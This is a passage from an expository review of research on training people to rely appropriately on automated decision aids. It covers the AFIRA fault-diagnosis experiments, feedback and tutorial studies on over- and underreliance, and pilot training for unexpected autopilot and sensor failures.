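Bahner and colleagues staged the other kind of failure, in which a fault occurs and AFIRA gives no alarm. Their 23 students practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. AFIRA detected all ten for about half the students and missed two for the others. To make sure these others knew about both misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault and told them every twenty minutes how well they had detected faults.

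The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers counted an omission error if a student had not responded to a missed fault by the time a reading passed the outer limit of its range.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
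| Omission errors at the first miss | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The drop at the first miss is far larger than any Skitka achieved with a briefing, which barely changed omission errors. The sample is tiny (the percentages fit 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11), but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. Those counts leave out two of the 23 students, and the paper doesn't explain why.

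The advantage was gone by the second miss. The trained students did no worse than before, but the students who had only been warned had caught up, because they had now experienced a miss themselves. Across both misses, the students who had only been warned averaged about one omission error, compared with about a third of an error for those who had practised with misses. Nearly all the benefit came at the first miss, which may be the one that causes harm outside a simulator.

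The students whose aid missed faults also kept written records and heard comments from the experimenter. The paper describes the records and comments only for that group. If the other students had neither, part of the effect may come from spending an hour deliberately looking for faults while someone marked the results. A trainer who copied the misses but left out the record-keeping might then get a smaller effect. A researcher could separate the two influences by having one group keep the same records and hear the same comments while working with an aid that never fails.

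### Protection against one kind of failure

The last row of the table limits how much a trainer can expect. Practice with misses made no visible difference to commission errors, and the two groups also checked AFIRA's diagnoses equally little before any failure occurred in the test, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. Put beside the experiment with false diagnoses, this makes a neat pattern:

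| Failure met in practice | Checking of diagnoses | Watching the gauges while AFIRA reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis | More | No change found |
| Missed fault | No change found | More |

Finding no significant change does not show that the course had no effect. With 11 or 12 students in each group, a course that halved commission errors would have had at most an even chance of producing a significant result. The Berlin group describes the upper-right finding as exploratory.

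The false diagnosis came last, after the two misses in the test, and this timing is stronger evidence for the pattern than the group comparison. By then every student had seen AFIRA miss two faults in the previous hour or so, and the students with the extra practice had seen it miss four. About 17 of the 23 still carried out the repair it wrongly recommended, so the misses had not taught most students a general habit of doubting the aid.

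The students became more careful only about the function that had failed. This also counts against the explanation that failure exposure works merely by making students suspect the experiment contains tricks, because students who suspected tricks should have become more careful about everything, including diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues regard this as a good sign. They contrast it with Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust of one function of a system spreads to its others. A student who has seen AFIRA miss faults but never misdiagnose one has no direct evidence against its diagnoses, so continuing to trust them is good calibration given that experience. If distrust had spread, the students might have rejected correct diagnoses.

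But the failures trainees see during a short course are a poor sample of the ways an aid can fail. The students were well calibrated to how AFIRA behaved in training, but badly calibrated to how it behaved afterwards. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course should cover every main function of the aid, including failures of each. That means two kinds of failure for AFIRA, but the number grows quickly for an aid that does more. Trainers can also stage only the failures that somebody has thought of.

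Manzey and colleagues don't say whether the wrong diagnoses their students met early and late in the session concerned the same fault, so it is unclear how narrow the lesson is within one kind of failure. The experiment shows a modest amount of transfer if the faults were different, but only tests memory of a single error if they were the same.

Experiencing misses may even make people more likely to follow a false diagnosis. After a series of misses, 74% of the students followed one, compared with about 12% to 43% in the other AutoCAMS experiments described here. Perhaps people who have learned that an aid overlooks faults come to trust the diagnoses it does give, or focus so much on the quiet periods that they have less attention for the alarms. Comparing the experiments can't settle this, because they used different versions of the simulator and different faults. A simpler explanation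 is that these students checked poorly from the start. Those with only a warning were already skipping about two-fifths of the relevant readings before they had seen any misses.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start of the session

The experiment with 88 students gives the best evidence that meeting a failure reduces commission errors. All the students practised with an AFIRA that was always right. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. After that, AFIRA was correct five or twenty times in a row before it gave the wrong diagnosis used as the test.

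| Correct diagnoses before the test | Followed the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 |
| Twenty | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single failure lasting a few minutes was associated with a drop of more than three-quarters in commission errors. Manzey and colleagues also measured how thoroughly students checked AFIRA's correct diagnoses in the two groups that worked with it for two hours. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The first group therefore skipped about one necessary reading in 38, and the second about one in 12. If a typical diagnosis takes three readings to verify, the first group checked roughly one diagnosis in 13 incompletely, and the second roughly one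 in four.

Despite the extra checking, the two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took from alarm to decision, which should reassure employers who worry that careful operators will be slow. But the students with the early failure checked more readings in about the same time, so they may have spent slightly less on each. Manzey and colleagues don't report whether the two students in this group who followed the final wrong diagnosis had skipped readings or overlooked what was in them.

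The students' trust in AFIRA followed a different pattern. Their ratings on a ten-point scale fell sharply after the early failure, were still low after five correct diagnoses, and then rose slowly over the next hour. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that about twenty correct diagnoses made up for the single wrong one. This presumably means that the students' trust returned to its starting level, because their ratings never reached those of the students who had seen no failure, whose trust had kept rising.

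Checking, by contrast, stayed near its maximum for the full two hours in the students who had met the failure. The Berlin group concludes that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the aid, and that the persistent checking is what lowered the risk of a commission error. If that is right, course designers would not need to worry much about trust gradually returning.

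### What 88 students can show

The overall difference, nine errors against two, is only just statistically significant. If the early failure had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur 4.9% of the time, according to an exact test for small counts. If one more student in the exposed groups had followed the wrong diagnosis, the result would not have been significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from two to thirty percentage points.

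The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. A lasting benefit should appear in the row for twenty correct diagnoses, where the students had worked for two hours since the failure. In that row, one group made three errors and the other made two. On its own, this result is consistent with anything from a reduction in the error rate of about 23 percentage points to an increase of about 14. The clear difference is in the other row, where the students were tested within half an hour of the early failure.

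The figures for checking come from the groups that worked for two hours, which showed almost no difference in errors. Manzey and colleagues therefore have good evidence that better checking persisted and that an early failure reduced errors soon afterwards, but the evidence for each comes from different students. It is reasonable to guess that the persistent checking prevented errors after two hours. But those students may have kept opening the gauges as a routine while paying less attention to them, which caused some of the errors in this experiment.

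The table is also weak evidence that the protection wears off. The measured protection fell from 27 percentage points after five diagnoses to under five points after twenty, but the number of exposed students who erred rose only from none to two. Most of the drop comes from the students who had seen no failure, who made fewer errors after twenty correct diagnoses than after five. With 22 people in each cell, that difference is probably noise, and the apparent fading may be too.

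Another possible explanation for the steady checking is that people settle on a way of checking within the first few faults and then repeat it, whatever they come to think of the aid. Checking stayed flat over the two hours in both groups, even among the students who had seen only correct diagnoses and whose trust was rising. In the experiment with 56 students, the share of necessary readings that students opened also did not change over three blocks of work. If this explanation is right, the early failure worked because it came while the routine was still forming, and the same failure an hour later might have done less.

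### A week later

All of these tests took place on the same day as the failure, so they don't measure the longer-term retention that matters to an employer. One experiment left a week between training and test. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task with an automatic system for repairing faults. Some used a completely reliable system, others used one that detected every fault but sometimes misdiagnosed one, and the rest used one that sometimes failed to detect a fault. A week later, everybody worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways.

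The people who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. This study added a delay, and its result fits what Bahner and colleagues found, which strengthens the worrying interpretation of their result. The training system had missed faults, but the diagnoses it did give were correct. Trainees may have learned accurately how reliable that system was, then applied what they learned to a system with different weaknesses.

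The training had also left the participants with different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test. In the experiment with 88 students, the difference in trust had narrowed after two hours but was still visible. In both cases, trust in the aid poorly predicted how people would act when it failed. A trust questionnaire could therefore easily mislead a trainer who was deciding whether a course had worked or whether people needed it again.

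This experiment did not test the comprehensive course that Bahner and colleagues recommend, because no group trained with both kinds of failure. The natural next experiment would compare four training groups (no failures, misses, false diagnoses, or both), with enough people in each to count errors instead of clicks. Training with both might combine the two benefits, or splitting the same hour of practice between them might leave too little time to produce either.

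### Choosing which failures to stage

Switching the aid off is the simplest failure for a trainer to arrange, but it may be the least useful against automation bias. In another experiment on a simulated process control task, people worked through several trials with an aid that was always right, and then it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. They took longer and were somewhat less accurate when it disappeared, but their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong.

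The difference makes sense, because people who see a blank screen know they have to find the fault themselves, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks like a correct one and may fit most of the gauge readings. Practice with the aid switched off maintains the manual skills people need to check its answers, but the AutoCAMS students already had those skills.

Missed faults lie in between. As in Skitka's flight simulator, nothing prompts the operator to look, but the evidence builds up as a reading drifts further from its target. That may be why one missed fault was enough to teach most of Bahner and colleagues' students to watch the gauges. In the experiment with the one-week delay, people also made far fewer errors when the system missed a fault than when it misdiagnosed one. If a course has time for only one kind of failure, these results favour practising with wrong diagnoses, provided that a missed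 fault at work would do no more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

The choice of faults that the aid misdiagnoses during practice also matters. In the experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues sorted the faults by how much work it took to verify a diagnosis. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students with the most automated version of AFIRA skipped the most steps on these laborious faults, mostly opening the gauges but leaving out the adjustments.

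A trainer could therefore stage failures on the cases that are most tedious to check, because those are the ones people stop checking. If trainees could spot a wrong diagnosis at a glance, they would learn that the aid can fail, but they might also conclude that a glance is enough to catch its errors.

### How early and how often

Trainers who stage failures also have to decide when to stage them. An early failure may have the advantage of coming before people settle into a routine, judging by the steady checking in the experiment with 88 students. A late failure might be more memorable because it contradicts a long run of success. When AFIRA first failed, after twenty correct diagnoses, the students' trust dropped slightly below its starting level. In the groups that saw it fail a second time, trust fell by less than it had the first time.

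That experiment can't show which order teaches more, because students whose first failure came late stopped work at that point and never faced another. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students given only a warning saw AFIRA detect 19 faults in a row, ten in practice and nine in the test, before it missed one. Three faults later it missed another, and most of these students caught it. This suggests that a late failure can teach people quickly, at least when the next one follows within the hour.

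Deciding how often the aid should fail is a harder problem. In the practice with misses, AFIRA failed on two faults out of ten, and in the test it failed on three out of fourteen, so the practice gave the students a fairly accurate idea of how often it would fail in the test. Real aids usually fail less often. If an aid errs once in 200 cases, trainees who work through ten faults an hour would need an average of twenty hours to see one failure. No course has time for this, so a trainer has to make the aid fail more often than it would in real use, and trainees who judge the aid by what they saw will think it much worse than it is.

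One remedy is for the trainer to tell trainees that the exercise fits a year's worth of failures into an afternoon, and to give them the aid's real error rate. That rate alone would give them little reason to keep checking, but the staged failure can add a memory of what happens when they don't check.

### What more checking costs

None of this evidence shows that experiencing failures in training makes people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues report how often the students who had experienced failures overruled AFIRA when it was right, or responded to faults that did not exist. If those errors rose, some of the benefit came from students trusting all advice less.

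AutoCAMS gives some reason to think they did not rise much. Its gauges show in nearly every case whether a diagnosis is correct, and the students knew how to read them, so a suspicious student who checked a correct diagnosis would usually confirm it.

Checking takes effort away from other work, though. Throughout the test, the students who had practised with misses opened about a third more readings than the others while AFIRA was reporting no fault, although only two faults went unannounced in 100 minutes. In a separate AutoCAMS experiment, students who had been awake for more than twenty hours were also more careful with the aid than when they were rested, apparently to compensate for their tiredness, but they did worse on the secondary tasks.

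Nobody had shown the tired students a failure, but they already knew how to check more thoroughly and did so once they had a reason. This suggests that failure exposure, too, works largely by giving people a reason to use skills they already have. If so, it would do little for trainees who lack those skills, and a course that starts with the staged failure and skips the hours of manual practice would leave out what trainees need to learn from the failure.

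The results bear on another claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. In ordinary practice with a good aid, people almost always see it be right. Before the working session, the 88 students had practised with an AFIRA that never failed, and another hour of that would have given them no new reason to check. The review's claim should not be taken to cover practice that includes failures, which is a different treatment.

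## Feedback on results and on one's own reliance

Practising with an aid that fails teaches people that it can be wrong, but not how often they would have been wrong without it. They need to know both to decide whose answer to prefer. Feedback can tell them, and it comes in three kinds:

- Outcome feedback tells a person after each decision whether it was right.
- Running totals show how many decisions the person and the aid have each got right so far.
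- Reliance feedback tells a person when they followed the aid wrongly or rejected it wrongly.

### Ten decisions

In a hypothetical task, a viewer decides whether each of ten photographs of terrain contains a camouflaged soldier. After each decision, the viewer sees an aid's answer and may switch to it.

| Photograph | First answer | Aid's answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Right |
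| 6 | Wrong | Right | Right (switched to the aid's answer) |
| 7 and 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept the first answer) |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched to the aid's answer) |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (the aid agreed) |

Without feedback, the viewer knows only that the aid agreed six times and disagreed four times.

Outcome feedback shows that the final answers to photographs 7 to 10 were wrong. There are only two possible answers, so a viewer who remembers the aid's answers can work out that it was right about 7 and 8. But the feedback is the same for all four photographs, even though the viewer should have relied on the aid more for 7 and 8 and less for 9. In a task with many possible answers, such as finding a fault in AutoCAMS, learning that your diagnosis was wrong doesn't show that the aid's was right.

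Running totals would show six correct first answers for the viewer and eight for the aid. This is like stating the aid's error rate, but with the viewer's own record for comparison. The comparison is useful because the viewer would have scored eight instead of six by accepting all the aid's answers. But the totals don't show which photographs the aid got wrong, so they can't help the viewer recognise another case like photograph 9.

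Viewers learn from reliance feedback that they should have switched to the aid's answer on photographs 7 and 8 but not on 9. To give this feedback, a trainer has to record a viewer's first answer before showing the aid's. If the viewer sees the aid's answer from the start, the records for photographs 9 and 10 look identical, and nobody can tell whether the aid caused the mistake or the viewer would have made it anyway.

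Photograph 10 is the hardest to learn from because the viewer and the aid gave the same wrong answer. Without outcome feedback, the aid's agreement looks like confirmation, so the viewer is probably surer of this answer than of the four that the aid disputed. Reliance feedback that covers only disagreements would miss the mistake. Outcome feedback would expose it, but changing how much the viewer trusted the aid would not have prevented it. Even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored nine, and would have had to look at the photograph again to get the tenth right.

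In a simulator, the trainer knows the right answers and can give any of this feedback. At work, mistakes that the person and the program share often stay hidden. If a radiologist and a program both wrongly pass a scan as clear, nobody orders the biopsy that would show the mistake.

### Refusing the better aid

Students in several experiments rejected an aid even after running totals showed it was better than they were. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes an experiment in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each. The students said whether a soldier was present, rated their confidence, and only then saw the aid's answer. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made.

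The students then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and others, the aid had made half as many errors as the student over 200 trials, and 67% of students still chose to ignore it.

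The totals covered enough slides to be convincing. If a student is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the aid will not outscore the student over ten slides. Over 200 slides, that chance is less than 1%.

The students' mistake was underreliance, the opposite of automation bias. The 81% figure describes their choices after the feedback, so it doesn't show how much the feedback changed those choices. They also chose right after seeing the totals, while the numbers were still fresh.

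One reason the totals didn't persuade students may be that so little money was at stake. With the accuracies in the example above, choosing their own answers would have cost them 50 cents on average. Some may have preferred to be paid for their own work, which is reasonable when the loss is this small but not when a patient's diagnosis depends on the choice.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors that can lead people to use automation badly. People may not realise that they can choose between the aid and doing the task themselves, they may misjudge which would work better, or they may knowingly choose the worse option. Totals can correct a misjudgment, but they won't change the mind of a student who believes the numbers and still prefers to do the task alone. In one of the coupon experiments,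 nearly a quarter of students explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. This sounds like misjudgment, although some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

### Which mistake feedback corrects

When students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, they seemed to rely on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues describe another experiment with the same kind of slides, in which the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Using the students' confidence ratings, the researchers estimated an error rate of 27% on slides where the aid was wrong and 13% on slides where it was right. They concluded that students were more likely to rely on the aid too much than too little.

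That is true of any given slide, but a good aid is right far more often than it is wrong. If the same error rates apply to each aid, the mistakes are distributed like this:

| Aid's accuracy | Slides lost by accepting wrong advice | Slides lost by rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 11.7% |

When the aid is right more than about two-thirds of the time, most errors come from underreliance. Feedback that corrected only underreliance could therefore improve people's overall results a good deal while leaving automation bias unchanged.

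A later experiment, which gave people either a strong aid or a weak one, had similar results. People with the strong aid initially used it too little, and feedback led them to use it more and improved their performance. People with the weak aid relied on it too much, and feedback did not change this. The researchers suggest that people may treat an aid like a teammate and leave part of the work to it, without comparing its ability with their own. If so, proof that the aid is weak would not change their behaviour much, because they did not base their decision to use it on its record.

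Underreliance may also hurt performance more as aids improve. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. As the aid became more useful, their performance fell further short of what they could have achieved with it, though they may still have done better with a good aid than with a poor one.

### Why people misjudge themselves and the aid

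People without outcome feedback can easily mistake their own errors for the aid's. Suppose a viewer is right 80% of the time and an aid 90% on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of cases, and the aid will be right in about 69% of those. A viewer who assumes they are always right will conclude that the aid is only 74% accurate and will find no evidence of their own mistakes.

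This could help explain why, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. The paper suggests that they also do so because they expect automation to be perfect and therefore give its errors too much weight. Outcome feedback should help a lot with the mistake in the example, because it shows which side was right in each disagreement. It may help less when people already know about the aid's errors and find them unforgivable.

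More experience can also improve people's estimates. Yu (2019) found that people's trust in a simple decision aid varied at first but came to approximate the aid's accuracy over a series of interactions. But people can recognise which of two aids is better and still underestimate both. Researchers call the ability to notice such differences sensitivity and distinguish it from calibration. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, varying how much people see of an aid and how obvious its errors are. How obvious the errors are matters most when there is no outcome feedback, because people can then count only the errors they notice.

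To decide whether to follow the aid, people need to know how accurate they are themselves, as well as how accurate the aid is. People tend to think they are better than average and to trust their own insight too much. According to the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, people who are bad at a task also lack the skill to notice this. Someone who can't follow a logical argument, for example, can't see where their own reasoning went wrong. Low performers' tendency to overrate themselves is called the Dunning-Kruger effect.

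### A tutorial for people who overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether a tutorial could correct such misjudgments and help people rely on AI more appropriately. They recruited 314 people online to answer 16 difficult multiple-choice logic questions, and analysed the results of the 249 who passed every attention check. People answered each question, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer.

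The experiment had three stages:

1. Everyone answered six questions, with an AI that was right about four of them, and estimated how many they had got right.
2. Everyone answered four more questions, with an AI that was right about two. About half the people received a tutorial at this stage, which showed them the correct answer after each question. If they were wrong, it also explained why the correct answer was right and theirs was not.
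3. Everyone answered another six questions without feedback, again with an AI that was right about four, and estimated their score again.

In the first stage, 101 people overestimated their score. They got 45% of the questions right, compared with 61% for people who estimated their score correctly and 72% for those who underestimated it. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the overestimators switched to its answer 32% of the time, while the other two groups switched about half the time. He et al. concluded that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on the AI.

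Underreliance could also cause overestimation, rather than result from it, by lowering people's scores. Suppose two people each think they got four questions right. One follows the AI and gets four right, while the other ignores it and gets two. Only the second counts as an overestimator, although both estimated the same score.

The tutorial appeared to correct people's self-assessments. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the analysis left out people who had estimated their first score correctly, and some of the 87 would probably have guessed their next score correctly without the tutorial. The paper does not compare their improvement with that of the people in the experiment who didn't get the tutorial.

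The effect on decisions seemed to depend on how people had misjudged themselves:

| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Started wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Started right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

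The tutorial appeared to reduce both underreliance and overreliance in people who overrated themselves and to increase both in people who underrated themselves, but only the effect on the underestimators met the study's strict standard of significance. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI, or that seeing the AI make mistakes put them off it.

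The underestimators switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements after the tutorial, compared with 47% before, which suggests they had not turned against it. The difference was in how often the AI happened to be right when they followed it.

Luck could produce the same pattern. People who had a bad run on the first six questions were more likely to count as overestimators, and people who had a good run were more likely to count as underestimators. Both groups' next scores would then move towards the average, as they do in the table. Across both sets of six questions, participants averaged 57% correct, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If everyone were equally able and every question equally hard, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 14 points. A person's score on six questions is therefore a poor predictor of their score on the next six.

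The more reliable comparison is between everyone assigned to the tutorial and everyone else. On the last six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. Its effects on three measures of how much people followed the AI came fairly close to significance, but the paper doesn't give the averages that would show whether the tutorial made people follow it more or less. For half the people, the researchers also highlighted the parts of the text that the AI had used, but this made no significant difference either.

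This experiment is still useful because the feedback had stopped by the time people took the final test. But that test came only minutes later, so even a clear benefit would have been weak evidence of retention. The AI was also wrong half the time in the tutorial but only a third of the time in the test, so people who judged its accuracy from the tutorial would have underestimated it in the test.

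### Learning where an aid is weak

He and colleagues recommend tutorials that show people both their own strengths and weaknesses and the AI's. Overall accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose an aid that detects soldiers in photographs is correct on 95% of those taken in daylight but only 60% of those taken at dusk, while a human viewer is correct on 80% of both. If four in five photographs were taken in daylight, the aid is correct 88% of the time overall, even though the viewer does better at dusk.

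Running totals would encourage the viewer to follow the aid every time and get 88% right. A viewer who knew the aid was weak at dusk could follow it on the daylight photographs, use their own judgment on the dusk ones, and get 92% right. They would accept fewer wrong answers while still following the aid's good advice in daylight, a combination that general warnings usually fail to achieve.

People would struggle to discover this weakness from a random set of practice cases. Of 20 photographs, about four would be taken at dusk, and the aid would get one or two of those wrong. It would probably also get a daylight photograph wrong, so the difference would be hard to notice. If the trainer instead chose ten photographs of each kind, the aid would make about four mistakes on the dusk photographs and perhaps one or none on the daylight ones.

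Like staged failures, this selection makes the aid look worse than it is. The aid would be right about roughly 78% of the selected photographs, slightly worse than the viewer. A trainer should therefore also tell people how common each kind of photograph is in real work, and test them on a realistic mixture.

A trainer also has to find the aid's weak areas, for example by comparing past decisions by people and the aid to find groups of cases where the people did better. As with explanations of an aid's errors, these groups are useful in a course only if people can recognise them. A viewer can see that a photograph was taken at dusk, but may not be able to see the statistical property that confuses a program.

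Earlier researchers tried several versions of this training, which He and colleagues summarise:

- Chiang and others told people that an AI might perform differently on different kinds of data. This brief lesson reduced overreliance when the AI handled cases unlike those it had learned from.
- Another experiment by Chiang and others taught people about machine learning more generally. It reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task but did not affect how much the weaker performers relied on the AI.
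- Lai and others designed tutorials to teach people the patterns that an AI had learned from its data, so that people could use those patterns themselves.

The difference between strong and weak performers makes sense, because weak performers who doubt the AI may do no better on their own. Knowing about dusk in the photograph example would not help a viewer who was right about only 60% of the dusk photographs. Lai's approach could help such people by improving their own skill, but they may learn the AI's mistakes as well as its useful patterns. Then the person and the AI would make the same mistakes more often, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer was right.

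### Learning while using an AI

People might also improve simply by working with an AI, but recent research suggests that not everyone does. A 2026 study by Riedl and Bogert, cited by de Jong, followed chess players who used AI feedback over time. Whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with the feedback. Because the players made that choice themselves, those who improved may have been more motivated to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show that a course could produce the same improvement by teaching everyone to use feedback the way those players did.

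Using an AI can also make it harder for people to judge their own ability. In another 2026 study that de Jong describes, Fernandes and others found that people did better at a task with a language model but became overconfident about their accuracy. Most asked the model once and did not follow up.

Feedback on the final answer would not fully correct this overconfidence, because the score combines the person's work with the AI's. A person who gets nine out of ten answers right with an AI might have got five or eight without it. A trainer can separate the two by asking the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer, or by including some cases without the AI, and then reporting the person's unaided score next to the combined one.

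## Training pilots and drivers for unexpected automation failures

The students who worked with AFIRA encountered its failures within hours of first using it. An airline pilot may fly with an autopilot for years before a sensor feeds it false data, and then has to deal with the failure during a routine flight. Airlines prepare pilots for this in simulators, where the pilots know that something will go wrong and often know what.

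### An announced failure and a real one

To deal with a failure, a pilot has to notice it, work out what it is and respond. If an instructor announces that an engine will fail during takeoff, the pilot practises only the response.

Pilots in a simulator can expect a failure even when the instructor hasn't warned them of one. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, pilots in a simulated takeoff quickly interpret the slightest abnormality as an engine failure. This is a good guess in a simulator, where failures are common. Suppose that an engine failure always makes the aircraft swerve, and that a gust does the same in one normal takeoff out of 100. If half of the simulated takeoffs include an engine failure, a swerve means engine failure 99% of the time. If engines fail in one real takeoff out of 100,000, a swerve means engine failure about 0.1% of the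 time. A pilot who has learned to recognise failures only in the simulator has therefore learned to expect them far more often than they occur in flight.

Real failures can also look different from the practised ones. Before an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, at least 13 other crews on similar aircraft had experienced the same sensor icing. Four crews did not recognise the problem, two mistook it for another fault, and none connected it with the correct response.

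*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the aircraft is close to a stall. Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist. But the sensor fault that set off MCAS also produced many alarms and false readings, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when the software acted.

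These crews struggled to identify a fault, which is a different problem from trusting an aid that seemed to be working. The two are related because a pilot who can't tell which sensor has failed can't tell which parts of the automation to stop following.

Surprise makes it harder to diagnose an automation failure. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in a study of startle and surprise that pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) reports that stronger startle during simulated emergencies was associated with slower responses to sounds in a second task.

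### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well ordinary training prepares pilots for emergencies that look different from the ones they practised. According to a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), 18 working Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies looked the way they did in training, but the pilots "frequently struggled or made critical errors" when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not met before.

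The same pilots flew both the familiar and unfamiliar versions, so they knew the right responses. Geven argues that recognising an emergency in its many forms is a separate skill, which standard drills don't teach. Some of the difficulty may also have come from the unfamiliar versions themselves, since unusual symptoms are probably harder to interpret regardless of training.

The experiment measured how pilots handled emergencies. It did not test whether they followed a faulty aid or compare kinds of training. Casner's advice to vary the drills and sometimes take pilots by surprise is a reasonable inference from the results, but he and his colleagues did not test it. Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher who had studied how pilots respond to a surprise stall, was more cautious. She told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned from scripted scenarios are "brittle", but that it was still unclear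 how to train pilots for surprise.

### Practising without knowing what will fail

A Dutch experiment with 20 airline pilots tested the kind of training that Casner recommends. The pilots all practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them knew little about. Half knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same version several times in a row. The others knew only that something would fail, and learned what it was after the first of every two attempts. The researchers also varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure for this second group, and alternated engine failures with rudder failures.

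In the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport. The right engine lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the uneven thrust could roll the aircraft harder than the remaining controls could correct, so the pilots had to land fast or use little power. They had practised with each failure separately, but had never practised landing with both.

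Nine of the ten pilots who had the unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. If the two kinds of practice were equally good, a gap that wide would occur less than 1% of the time. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds to recognise the engine failure, but the first group handled it better. As the aircraft slowed to the critical speed, they had the working engine at 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% for the other group.

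Three pilots in the successful group had lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice, so they had already experienced the main danger. The result remained significant without them. The experiment can't show whether the surprise, the variation or the mixed order caused the difference, because the same pilots received all three.

Before the landing test, the pilots faced another failure, which is more relevant to automation bias. After takeoff, the airspeed reading began to fall below the true speed, and the error grew by one knot every second. The angle of the nose, the rate of climb and the speed over the ground all showed that the reading was wrong. Although an airspeed indicator gives no advice, a pilot who believes a false reading despite such evidence makes much the same mistake as a student who believes a false diagnosis from AFIRA.

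The pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average, by which time the reading should have been more than 100 knots too low. Those who had practised with unpredictable problems averaged 118 seconds and the others 136, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment had nine usable times in each group, so it could have missed a real advantage of half a minute. Still, it provides no evidence that unpredictable practice with engine and rudder problems makes pilots better at doubting an instrument. The clear benefit of that practice was better handling of the aircraft in a new problem that used the same principles.

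### Working out what the autopilot can still do

Pilots who know that an autopilot has a fault still need to know which of its functions they can trust. For example, if the pitot tube, the sensor that measures airspeed, is blocked, the indicated speed rises as the aircraft climbs, even if the real speed doesn't. An autopilot mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed therefore won't work correctly, but a mode that climbs at a chosen number of feet per minute will, because it doesn't use that sensor. A pilot who understands this can switch modes instead of turning off the autopilot.

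Many pilots seem to lack this understanding. A working group on flight deck automation found gaps in pilots' knowledge in about 40% of the accidents it analysed. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to improve this understanding in 45 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines. Each pilot had a short lesson on how the autopilot works, then two hours of simulator training that included practice with five failures.

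The first time each failure occurred, the three groups practised differently:

- Pilots in the control group learned beforehand what would fail and what to do.
- Pilots in the unguided group had to work it out for themselves.
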